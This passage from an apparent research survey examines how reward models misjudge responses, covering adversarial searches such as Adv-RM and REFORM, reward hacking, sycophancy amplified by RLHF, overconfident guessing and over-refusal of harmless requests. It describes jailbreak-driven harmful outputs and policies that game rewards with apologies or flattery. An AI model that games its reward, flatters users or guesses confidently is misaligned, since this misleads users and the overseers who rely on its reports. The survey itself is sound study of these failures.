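The first reward model, R₁, is the target of the attack. The second, R₂, may differ from R₁ only in the order of its training data, or it may be a separate product. Bukharin and colleagues rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt x, they set a threshold T(x) to R₁'s average score for the starting model's responses.

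They could then have rewarded the policy for any disagreement between the two models, provided that the target's score stayed above T(x). But two reward models can disagree about a response that both rate highly, for example by scoring it 2 and 5. To find responses that are probably bad, they give extra weight to a low score from the second model:

R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

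R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

Here λ is between 8 and 12, and C is a constant large enough that a response below the threshold gets a lower reward than one above it. The next table shows the calculation for three invented responses, with λ = 10, C = 25 and a threshold of 0.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models score it highly | 2.0 | 1.5 | −13.0 |
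| Only the target accepts it | 0.1 | −2.0 | 20.1 |
| Both models reject it | −0.5 | −3.0 | −25.5 |

Below the threshold, a policy can increase its reward only by raising the target's score, so it crosses the threshold first. Above the threshold, lowering R₂ by one point is worth as much as raising R₁ by ten, so training puts little pressure on the policy to raise the target's score further. Threshold training for variety has a similar structure, but entropy, rather than evidence of the target's mistakes, determines where in the accepted set the policy moves.

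### What the search found

Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. By the standard criterion, an attack succeeded if the target reward model scored one response higher and the gold model scored the other higher. The strict criterion required a response to score above average on the target and in roughly the bottom 5 per cent on the gold model. They then attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to judge 50 pairs for each method. The comparison policy was trained only to maximise the target's score, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

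| Test | Adv-RM | Maximising the target |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, standard criterion | 99–100% | 8% |
| Synthetic, strict criterion | 93–100% | 1–3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, human judges | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, human judges | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, human judges | 79% | 18% |

In the synthetic setting, the target reward model gave Adv-RM's responses about the same scores as ordinary ones. These errors were therefore not at the top of the scale, and a policy trained to maximise the score could easily have missed them. This is good evidence that a reward model can give very bad responses ordinary scores, which the case against spreading out depends on. The policy that maximised the target's score mostly wrote decent responses with quirks such as too much formatting.

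The Adv-RM result is weaker evidence about what threshold training would do, because Adv-RM had a second reward model to direct it towards the target's mistakes. In the synthetic test, it also made four attempts at each prompt and kept the one with the most disagreement. The maximising policy had neither kind of help. When Bukharin and colleagues removed the extra weight on the second model, strict success fell from 93 to 16 per cent. They did not try an entropy bonus in place of the second model, so the experiment doesn't measure how often variety alone would lead a policy to these responses.

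Removing the threshold left no strict successes. A simple explanation is that, without it, the policy can earn a high reward by writing text that both models reject, and text that the target rejects can't count as a successful attack. The threshold kept the search on responses that the target got wrong. The result therefore doesn't prove that thresholds expose errors that other objectives miss.

Maximising reward does sometimes find errors. The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues found them without a threshold or a second reward model. But that search started from nonsense text, whereas the maximising policy in the Adv-RM experiments started from fluent text and trained for only 150 steps in the synthetic test. The starting point and length of the search may matter as much as the objective.

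The outputs Adv-RM found are also quite different from the ones people fear. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one accepted text without punctuation. None of these faults makes a response dangerous or dishonest, and a reader would spot most of them at a glance.

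A language model acting as judge might miss attacks that human judges confirm. Human judges confirmed 83 per cent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71 per cent and Llama 405B only 24 per cent. Part of the gap arises because a language-model judge had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation. The same rule applied to attacks on the other two reward models. Even so, a developer who relied on Llama 405B would have missed most of the attacks that human judges confirmed.

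### What retraining on the finds repaired

A reward model can learn from its exposed errors. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the bad responses with better ones from the starting model, added the pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, Adv-RM could no longer find successful attacks. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Their peak quality in the synthetic test rose only slightly, so the main gain was stability. The whole procedure used about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

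*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) adds supporting evidence from experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained on adversarially hardened reward models drifted less from the reference model, and a language-model judge preferred their outputs.

Retraining raised the reward model's overall RewardBench score from 0.833 to 0.840 but left its safety score essentially unchanged (0.854 before, 0.851 after), as one would expect from training on missing punctuation and stray gibberish. The safety part of the benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks given pairs correctly, so unsafe blind spots that those pairs don't cover could have changed, but nothing in these results suggests that they did.

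Adding more than about 1,000 of the bad responses made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the responses were too similar. A search for errors can keep finding the same few kinds, and more variety would have been useful here. A developer who wants a broad list of a reward model's faults therefore has good reason to reward entropy in the policy that searches for them, even if it is unwise to do so in the policy that serves users.

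### Searches that begin with a known fault

A search can also start with a response whose quality is already known, rather than inferring from disagreement that a response is bad. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with a method called REFORM. To find bad responses that score well, it trains a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that the policy tends to write what people rejected. At each step, REFORM takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and chooses among them by adding the reward model's score for the text so far to a bonus for likely tokens. This steers the policy's bad content towards wording that scores well. To find good responses that score badly, REFORM uses a policy trained on the original labels and steers towards a low score. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 then check that each response is still as harmful or harmless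 as intended.

Unlike Adv-RM, this search found unsafe answers above the threshold. For a prompt asking how to steal personal data without the owner's knowledge, the reward model gave 3.4 to the answer labellers preferred and 6.0 to a misspelled answer explaining how to do it. The reward model also scored safe answers too low. For a prompt about attacking a financial institution, it gave −1.2 to a clumsy refusal full of stray capitals, but 3.3 and 2.1 to two answers that described possible attacks. A threshold of 0 would accept both harmful answers and reject the refusal. The labellers' choices explain part of this, since they preferred a harmful answer to each prompt.

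REFORM was better than cruder methods at finding good responses with low scores, but it had no clear advantage at finding bad responses with high scores. One of the cruder methods was to ask a language model for random changes to a rejected response. Their success is the more worrying result for threshold training, because it suggests that a bad response can outscore a good one without an elaborate search. The reward models ranked only 63 and 69 per cent of ordinary test pairs correctly, so such errors may be harder to find in better models.

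Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5 per cent of training pairs that were easiest for the reward model, added corrected versions of the failures near them and retrained the model from scratch. On average, the new models handled padding, repetition and misspelling better and lost less than 2 points of accuracy on ordinary pairs. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the failures alone, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 69 to about 52 per cent, close to chance. They acknowledge that generating every failure may be impossible.

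RewardExplainer (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of reward model errors instead of examples. The researchers train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, for instance because it sounds more confident. They test each explanation by editing both responses. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. The explainer learns from the explanations that pass both tests. On one reward model, 48 per cent of its explanations passed, compared with 36 per cent of GPT-4o's.

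From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six behaviours that seem to earn reward without improving an answer. These are padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, mentioning loosely related uses, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The last two bear on honesty. In their example, assertive wording changes "you can expect around 70% accuracy" to "you should expect", and a precise statement of uncertainty adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", which has no basis in the question. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that five high-quality reward models still favour overconfidence, length and sycophancy.

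Errors of this kind can occur anywhere on the scale. A writer can add a firm tone to almost any answer, good or bad, and so raise its score from just below the threshold to just above it. Answers in the middle and at the top of the scale would then share the same fault, and neither stopping early nor seeking higher scores would avoid it.

He and colleagues used the six behaviours to build corrective training pairs. Training on these pairs raised RM-Mistral-7B's score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7. But an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the discovered behaviours account for less than a third of the improvement.

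### Predicting which failures will grow

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a simple rule for predicting, before training, which reward model errors will matter. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it with Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of the attempt. For comparison, they also trained it on the simulator's own record of whether the drawer had opened.

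| Training signal | Opens the right drawer | Opens the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% |

The success rate looked good during training with Robometer, a reward model that scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures are attempts that achieve nothing. When the failure is an attempt that opens the wrong drawer, the figure drops to 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

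The rule follows from the standard solution for training with a KL penalty, in which each output's probability grows in proportion to e^(r/β). At the start of training, when 1/β is small, the frequency p of any type of outcome changes according to

d ln p / d(1/β) = average reward of that type − average reward of all outputs

So a failure becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outputs it is compared with, even if successes score higher. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common, while feeble attempts became less common.

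Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that needs only the untrained policy's attempts, labelled by type of failure. The check was correct in all nine of their main studies, in seven of them before training began. When the robot had to stack a red cube beside a decoy, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of stacked decoys from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and cut it from 18 per cent to zero in the other two. The drawer result also held on a physical robot.

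Since RLHF has the same solution, the rule should apply to language models, and Luo and colleagues note that earlier work had derived the same condition for sycophancy. The rule is equally simple for an anchored threshold, where filtering multiplies the share of any type of output by its pass rate divided by the overall pass rate. If 30 per cent of the reference model's responses clear the threshold, but 60 per cent of its false claims about mould do, those claims become twice as common. A developer could detect this by labelling a few hundred responses, but the check is of little use for an unanchored policy.

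The check also can't detect failures that are absent from the first sample. Some theory suggests that these matter less. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy trained to maximise a flawed reward. If its responses have no features in common, the score that determines a response's probability changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

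An overrated response gains little probability if it is rare or its reward is below average. Shang and colleagues class both kinds of error as mostly benign. The harmful errors are above-average rewards for bad responses that the policy already produces fairly often.

An entropy bonus with weight α adds the term α(−ln π(y) − H) inside the brackets, where H is the policy's entropy. For a response with a probability of one in a million, this term is at most 13.8α, and multiplying it by π(y) leaves at most 0.000014α. By comparison, a response with a probability of 10 per cent and a one-point advantage changes at a rate of 0.1. In this model, therefore, training is slow to find rare errors even when it rewards variety.

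This is only partly reassuring. Shang and colleagues' guarantee about rare responses weakens exponentially during training, so it is strongest for short runs. And because responses in a real language model share nearly all their features, training that rewards a confident tone in common answers can also make rare confident falsehoods more likely, even if the policy has never sampled one.

### What a search needs besides variety

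Variety alone finds few reward model errors. Before any training, the gibberish attack with a shuffled vocabulary produced text very unlike the reward model's data, but only 1.1 per cent of it outscored GPT-5's answers. The attack succeeded only after training against the score. Zhang and colleagues did not need anyone to judge whether the high-scoring outputs were errors, because almost any output was bound to be nonsense.

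Even a complete search needs outside judgement to identify errors. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. This covered every possible one-token response, up to about 256,000 for each model. Two-token responses would have numbered up to about 65 billion. The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer. One small model put "love" and "wonder" near the top, and near the bottom it gave "blacks" almost the same score as "killers". The scores alone don't show that the second result is a fault, so the researchers had to recognise it themselves. They also compared the rankings with votes from a website where volunteers choose which of two things they prefer.

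Adv-RM uses the second reward model in place of such judgement, but this works only for some kinds of responses. Among ordinary responses in the synthetic test, disagreement between the two models was almost unrelated to the gold score (correlation −0.05). Among the strange responses that Adv-RM produced, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement therefore detects gibberish fairly well but is a poor way to find subtle faults in fluent answers.

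Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that every reward model overrates. Its reward function steers the policy away from them. Suppose both models learned from labellers who believed that vinegar prevents mould permanently, and both score that claim at 1.7. With λ = 10, the policy receives a reward of 1.7 − 17 = −15.3 for making the claim, so it learns to write something else. A search with an entropy bonus and no second model would not penalise the claim in this way. It might produce the claim many times, but only a judge who knew something about mould could identify it as an error.

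## How much a quality score says about safety

The searches described so far mostly found gibberish, repeated prompts and missing punctuation. Whether a high score also rules out unsafe answers depends on whether and how the reward model learned about safety. A quality score can reflect safety through the instructions raters follow, the prompts a developer chooses and the responses raters compare.

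### What the raters looked at

UltraFeedback, the dataset on which Pan and colleagues trained QEMPO offline, has no rating for safety. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and collected four responses to each from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers did not deliberately add safety-oriented conversations, and they warn that models trained on the data could still behave in toxic or unethical ways under adversarial prompting.

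The instruction-following template gives a 5 to a response that meets every requirement of the prompt and a 1 to a response unrelated to the task. Suppose a rater applies it literally to a request for help with a burglary. A competent burglary plan could earn 5 on all four qualities, for a mean of 5. A polite refusal might earn 5 for truthfulness and honesty but 1 for the other two, for a mean of 3. Adding safety as a fifth rating, with 1 for the plan and 5 for the refusal, would still leave the plan ahead, 4.2 to 3.4. The safety rating would need more than twice the weight of each other rating for the refusal to score higher.

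GPT-4's own safety training probably influenced its ratings. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model against a reward model built partly on UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 scored the trained model's answers to questions about toxicity and ethics above GPT-3.5's. Some concern for safety may therefore enter the data through GPT-4's ratings. But answering a question about ethics well is different from refusing a harmful request, and GPT-4 both rated the training data and judged the trained model's answers.

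The choice of responses can leave a gap even if the instructions and prompts cover safety. If all the responses to a harmful prompt are refusals, a reward model learns which refusals people prefer but not how bad it would be to comply. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. Most recent language models refused correctly, so they had to include models with intentionally weak safeguards and use simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round those safeguards. A developer who samples only from well-behaved models will collect few harmful answers, so the reward model's training data will barely cover them.

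### What a high safety score measures

Reward models do well on the safety part of RewardBench 2. This part has 450 prompts, each with one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model gets a point when it gives the correct response the highest score, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The table shows some of the leading reward models of mid-2025 and two general language models used as judges.

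| Reward model or judge | Safety | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Average of six parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.2 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 79.5 |

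By these figures, safety is among the areas where reward models are most accurate, but the benchmark covers only the responses its builders collected. The model in the top row is the one that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers, and human judges confirmed every Adv-RM attack they examined on the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

The safety score also can't show whether a reward model is too cautious, because in every item the correct response does not comply and the three wrong ones do. One prompt, for example, asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct response apologizes and declines, while the wrong ones begin to explain. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get full marks. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the older RewardBench includes both pairs in which the model should refuse and pairs in which it should not.

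The safety part of RewardBench 2 also doesn't cover dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question. For example, a model shouldn't refuse to explain how to remove mould from a ceiling, but an answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar is wrong in a way that could hurt someone. If the benchmark included such an answer at all, it would count as a factual error, and reward models are considerably worse at finding those.

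A more basic problem for threshold training is that the benchmark tests rankings. Suppose a harmful prompt has 100 possible refusals, all scoring 2.0, and 10,000 possible harmful answers, all scoring 1.2. The reward model ranks every refusal above every harmful answer, so its safety score is perfect. But a threshold of 1.0 accepts both kinds of response, and a policy spread evenly over the accepted set gives a harmful answer 99 per cent of the time. Under QEMPO's formula, the harmful share is 65 per cent with λ = 5 and 3 per cent with λ = 10. An anchored threshold leaves it at 1 per cent if the reference model refuses 99 times in 100, and a policy that maximises the score always refuses.

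The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is probably realistic, since there are far more ways to fulfil a request than to decline it. Entropy therefore favours compliance unless refusals score much higher, and a ranking test doesn't measure the size of that gap.

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 comes closer to testing what matters for a threshold. It uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The same test on harmful prompts would be more informative about threshold training than the current safety score is. A developer would still have to check that one threshold suits different prompts.

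### Safety scores and the models trained on them

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models. They compared two collections of preference data, Tulu and Skywork, using the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. Tulu data gave a safety score of 81.1 and a factuality score of 74.3, while Skywork data gave 88.0 for safety but only 62.9 for factuality. Training on both gave 89.8 for safety and 73.3 for factuality. Two reward models meant to measure quality can therefore differ by several points on safety because of their data alone.

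Making the reward model bigger did not improve its safety score. With the combined data, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the average score by three or four points in each of two model families, but the safety score fell from 89.6 to 88.4 in one and from 89.8 to 86.9 in the other. Drops of that size could be due to chance with only 450 prompts.

It is still an open question whether a reward model's safety score predicts the safety of a policy trained on it. To test whether the benchmark predicts usefulness, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks. The models' average benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the average quality of their picks. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual questions, instruction-following and chat, but not safety.

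The link was much weaker when they used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. A reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised the policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.2. Another scored 72.9 but came from a different model family than the policy, and it raised the average only to 54.5. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. If benchmark scores predict a trained policy's general quality this poorly, there is little reason to trust the safety score to predict its safety.

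### When the form of an answer stands in for safety

The reward model in the REFORM experiments scored harmful instructions too high and a clumsy refusal too low. Reward models sometimes also make the opposite error and reward the usual signs of a safe answer for their own sake.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising to earn the inflated rewards, and training collapsed. They offer the run as an illustration and do not estimate how common such collapses are. The error could have come from comparisons about harmful requests. The refusal should win those comparisons, and refusals often begin with an apology, so "I'm sorry" predicts the winner. The safety part of RewardBench 2 would probably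 have scored this reward model higher because of this fault.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a milder case. After training, the smallest Qwen model in the study (0.6 billion parameters) began nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then "However". Many of the responses were truthful. The researchers suspect that the model had learned a style that earned high rewards regardless of content. The study's Llama models had only mild habits of this kind, such as opening with "Certainly".

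The apology case, if anything, favours thresholds. Once a response clears the threshold, another apology adds no reward, and an entropy bonus discourages a policy from giving everyone the same response. However, an apology could still lift a bad answer over the threshold. For example, a response might apologise for being unable to help, as a refusal would, and then comply anyway. Rewarding variety does not discourage such responses.

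Dialect could cause the same kind of error. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on how language models' outputs vary, notes that training corpora systematically underrepresent dialects and smaller languages. Reward models start from language models trained on such corpora, so they probably cover dialects poorly too. A reward model that marks down a clumsy refusal for its stray capitals might also mark down sound safety advice in a non-standard dialect and pass bad advice in polished standard English. For answers near the threshold, even a modest penalty would mean rejection. This is an inference from the coverage problem, and the size of the effect on safety-related answers would need to be measured.

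Developers can't solve the problem just by adding more safety data. *RISA* (2026), which proposes a way to correct refusals after a model has drafted its response, cites evidence that a small amount of safety data makes models safer, while too much makes them refuse harmless requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which safety no longer depends on a general quality score. A separate judge sees both the task and the response, and scores behaviour on harmful and harmless tasks, which together make up 5 per cent of the training mixture. Even with this judge, using a larger model in the same set-up nearly halved refusals of harmless requests, but the model also refused somewhat fewer harmful ones.

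### Does training for diversity make outputs less safe?

The obvious test is to train one model for quality alone and another for quality and diversity, give both the same harmful requests, and count the unsafe answers. Pan and colleagues did not run this test on QEMPO, and the results described earlier for Soft Preference Learning, DivPO and Darling do not include rates of unsafe outputs.

Research on diversity and safety has mostly studied how safety training reduces diversity. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) considers the problem of making AI safe without making it uniform understudied. He also argues that giving up diversity does not guarantee safety. That seems right, since a model can be uniformly unsafe. But restoring the lost diversity could still make a model less safe, because some of what training removed was unsafe.

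Dhingra explains that variety is useful in creative tasks such as brainstorming, where ten different answers are better than ten similar ones. But a model should handle a harmful request the same way every time, however the user words it, and any variation is a failure. Many prompts call for both variety and consistency. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should hear about a range of treatments but never receive a dangerous dosage. An entropy bonus applied with the same weight to every prompt can't encourage a range of treatments without also encouraging variation that could include a fatal dosage.

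Average rates of harm can hide this. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 1 per cent of harmful requests. The first complies with the same 1 per cent of requests every time and refuses the rest, while the second has a 1 per cent chance of complying with any request. A test that draws one response per prompt finds no difference between them. But an attacker who sends the same request 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer from the second model, whatever the request. With the first model, the attacker still fails on 99 requests out of 100. The attacker's chance of success is pass@k, with an unsafe answer counted as a pass. A safety test of a diversity-trained model therefore has to draw many responses to each prompt.

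### Diverse training data is a different thing

One experiment does connect diversity with dangerous outputs, but the diversity was in the training data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to the questions in Dolly, a general dataset of about 15,000 prompts. In some versions of the data, a single Llama model had written the answers; in others, four models from different developers had; and one version used the original human answers. They trained the models to imitate these answers, without a reward model, threshold or entropy bonus.

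Schaffelder and Gatt then gave the models harmful questions, with and without jailbreak prompts. A language-model judge rated each response for harmfulness and quality on separate scales from 1 to 5, with safety deliberately left out of the quality rating. They call ratings of 4 or more on both scales the "danger zone", because a clear and competent harmful answer is more useful to an attacker than an incoherent one.

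With jailbreaks, 39.4 per cent of all responses from the 8-billion-parameter models fell in the danger zone. This is the most direct evidence here of how a quality score relates to safety when it wasn't designed to measure safety. A threshold of 4 on that quality scale would have accepted all of those responses. It would also have removed many of the harmful responses from the models trained on human answers, which were often poorly written. Such a threshold removes the harmful answers that are least useful to an attacker and keeps the rest.

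The effect of diverse data depended on the size of the models that wrote it.

| Who wrote the training answers | Effect on dangerous outputs |
|---|---|
| One small model | The worst case for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 36.3% of its danger zone; also a high share (44.2%) for the 70-billion-parameter model |
| Several small models | Fewer dangerous outputs than with one small model |
| One medium-sized model | Fewer than with one small model (70-billion-parameter model only) |
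| Several larger models | More than with several small models, rising with their size (70-billion-parameter model only) |

If the four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model (single-source, multi-source, human and untouched) answered the same number of prompts, the 36.3 per cent share means that about 57 per cent of the single-source version's responses were in the danger zone. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models, each cautious about risky requests in its own way, may give the trained model conflicting signals that weaken its safeguards, but they did not test this. They also caution that mixing sources changes the style and safety characteristics of the data as well as its diversity, and that they did not check the judge's ratings against people's. The judge was a Llama-3.1 model, from the same family as the models it rated.

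The study also measured perplexity, a rough proxy for output diversity. Here it reflects how unlikely each trained model's ordinary answers were under the original Llama model. For the 70-billion-parameter model trained on several sources, mean perplexity was 1.38 with small source models, 1.26 with medium ones and 1.42 with large ones. Dangerous outputs rose steadily from the first version to the third. The more unusual outputs were therefore not consistently the more dangerous ones, although this comparison covers only three versions of one model.

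## How much a quality score says about honesty

A reward model receives only the prompt and the response, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether an answer is honest, because honesty depends on what the model that wrote it believes. Danger can be visible in the text, as when a chemist reads a recommendation to mix bleach with vinegar.

If two language models answer the same prompt with the same sentence, that mould killed with vinegar never comes back, and only one of them believes it, both answers get the same score. The reward model calculates the score r(x, y) only from the prompt x and the answer y, so no threshold can accept one answer and reject the other.

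Any rule that judges honesty from only the prompt and the response must give the same verdict each time the same pair appears, whether or not the model believes what it wrote. If the model believes the response in a share q of those cases, the rule is right at most q or 1 − q of the time, whichever is larger. When q is 60 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent. Training a reward model on more comparisons helps it predict what people prefer but doesn't raise this limit. Statements of confidence have the same problem. "Vinegar probably works" is a fair report from a model that is 65 per cent sure and an understatement from one that is 99 per cent sure.

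A quality score can still be evidence about honesty where labellers can check the facts. If most models know a fact, a model that denies it is probably being dishonest, so a reward model that gives the false statement a lower score also discourages some dishonesty. This indirect effect is absent on questions labellers can't check.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because agreement with the user goes together with perceived quality. This is too strong for all preference data, since well-informed labellers who preferred corrections would train a reward model to score corrections higher. The claim is more plausible for ordinary preference data. When He and colleagues gave three reward models more data of this kind, all three became better at resisting reward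 hacking overall, but their scores on the sycophancy part of the test fell by 2 to 5 points.

### A preference for answers without doubt

Reward models can discourage a model from expressing how sure it is. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements received an average reward score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with words that strengthen them and −1.86 for statements with words that weaken them. In the human preference data, people also slightly preferred plain text to strengthened text and disliked expressions of uncertainty.

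A threshold of 1.0 would accept the average plain statement and reject the average hedged one. Rewarding variety would not restore the hedged answers, because they score below the threshold. A policy could learn to give ten different answers to a hard question, all in the same confident tone.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) isolates the effect of stated confidence by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models it tested consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether the answer was the good one or the bad one in its original pair.

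These are older reward models, but Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues found related faults in newer ones (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). They rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, keeping the rest as similar as they could. Three people judged each of 100 pairs for every feature. Across the five features, the models' preferences contradicted the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases, and the reward models did so more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements escape criticism in training data because they are hard to prove false. Vagueness lets a model avoid errors without admitting it doesn't know. Retraining on pairs that penalised the five features reduced the disagreement only to 32.5 per cent.

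A language model used as an independent judge can share the policy's bias toward flattery, or have a stronger one, even if it took no part in training. In the flattery results, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. Three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

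### When agreement beats correction

Flattery matters most when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

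That gap predicted the effect of optimisation. Picking the best of more and more responses made the model more sycophantic on prompts where endorsement scored higher, and more truthful on the rest. A reward model can therefore improve truthfulness on most questions and still make a large minority of answers worse.

For training with a KL penalty, Shapira and colleagues derive the size of the change. If a share p of the reference model's responses endorse the user's mistake, training changes that share by

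p(1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / w

where w₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over endorsing responses, w₀ is its average over correcting ones and w is its average over all responses. Suppose w₁ is twice w₀. If the reference model endorses the mistake 1 per cent of the time, the trained model does so about 2 per cent of the time. If the reference model is evenly split, the share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A model that firmly gives the right answer is hard to corrupt, because it offers the reward model few endorsements to favour.

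The same formula holds for an anchored threshold if you replace the weights with the share of each kind of response that passes. It also suggests that spreading a policy out before or during reward training is risky, because a model that was nearly certain of the right answer becomes more evenly split between answers, and a small bias in the reward then has more effect. Shapira and colleagues did not test this, and their formula assumes that training reaches its ideal solution.

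### Why guessing pays

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary grading favours guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns, however small p is.

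Now suppose that each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). At 80 per cent confidence, a model gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70 per cent, it loses 0.2 points on average and should abstain. At exactly 75 per cent, the two choices are equally good.

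Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, gives an example of the result from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

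*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, warning that rewarding confidence and length leads a policy to invent details. A quality threshold can make the incentive to guess stronger than it is in an exam. An examiner knows the answer, so a guess earns a point only when it happens to be right. A reward model that can't check the fact may accept every fluent guess and reject "I don't know", in which case guessing always passes, whatever the value of p. A developer can't fix this by subtracting 3 points for each error, because the reward model can't identify the errors.

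Strong models differ widely in how often they guess. Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on four frontier models. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to nearly all instead of abstaining, Grok 4 and GPT-5 to roughly nine in ten, and Claude Opus 4.5 to about half. When the prompt stated scoring equivalent to the 3-point penalty, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time.

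These results don't show which part of training makes a model guess. A low rate of guessing also doesn't prove that a model is honest, because a model that abstains on nearly everything would rarely guess either.

### Training for persuasion

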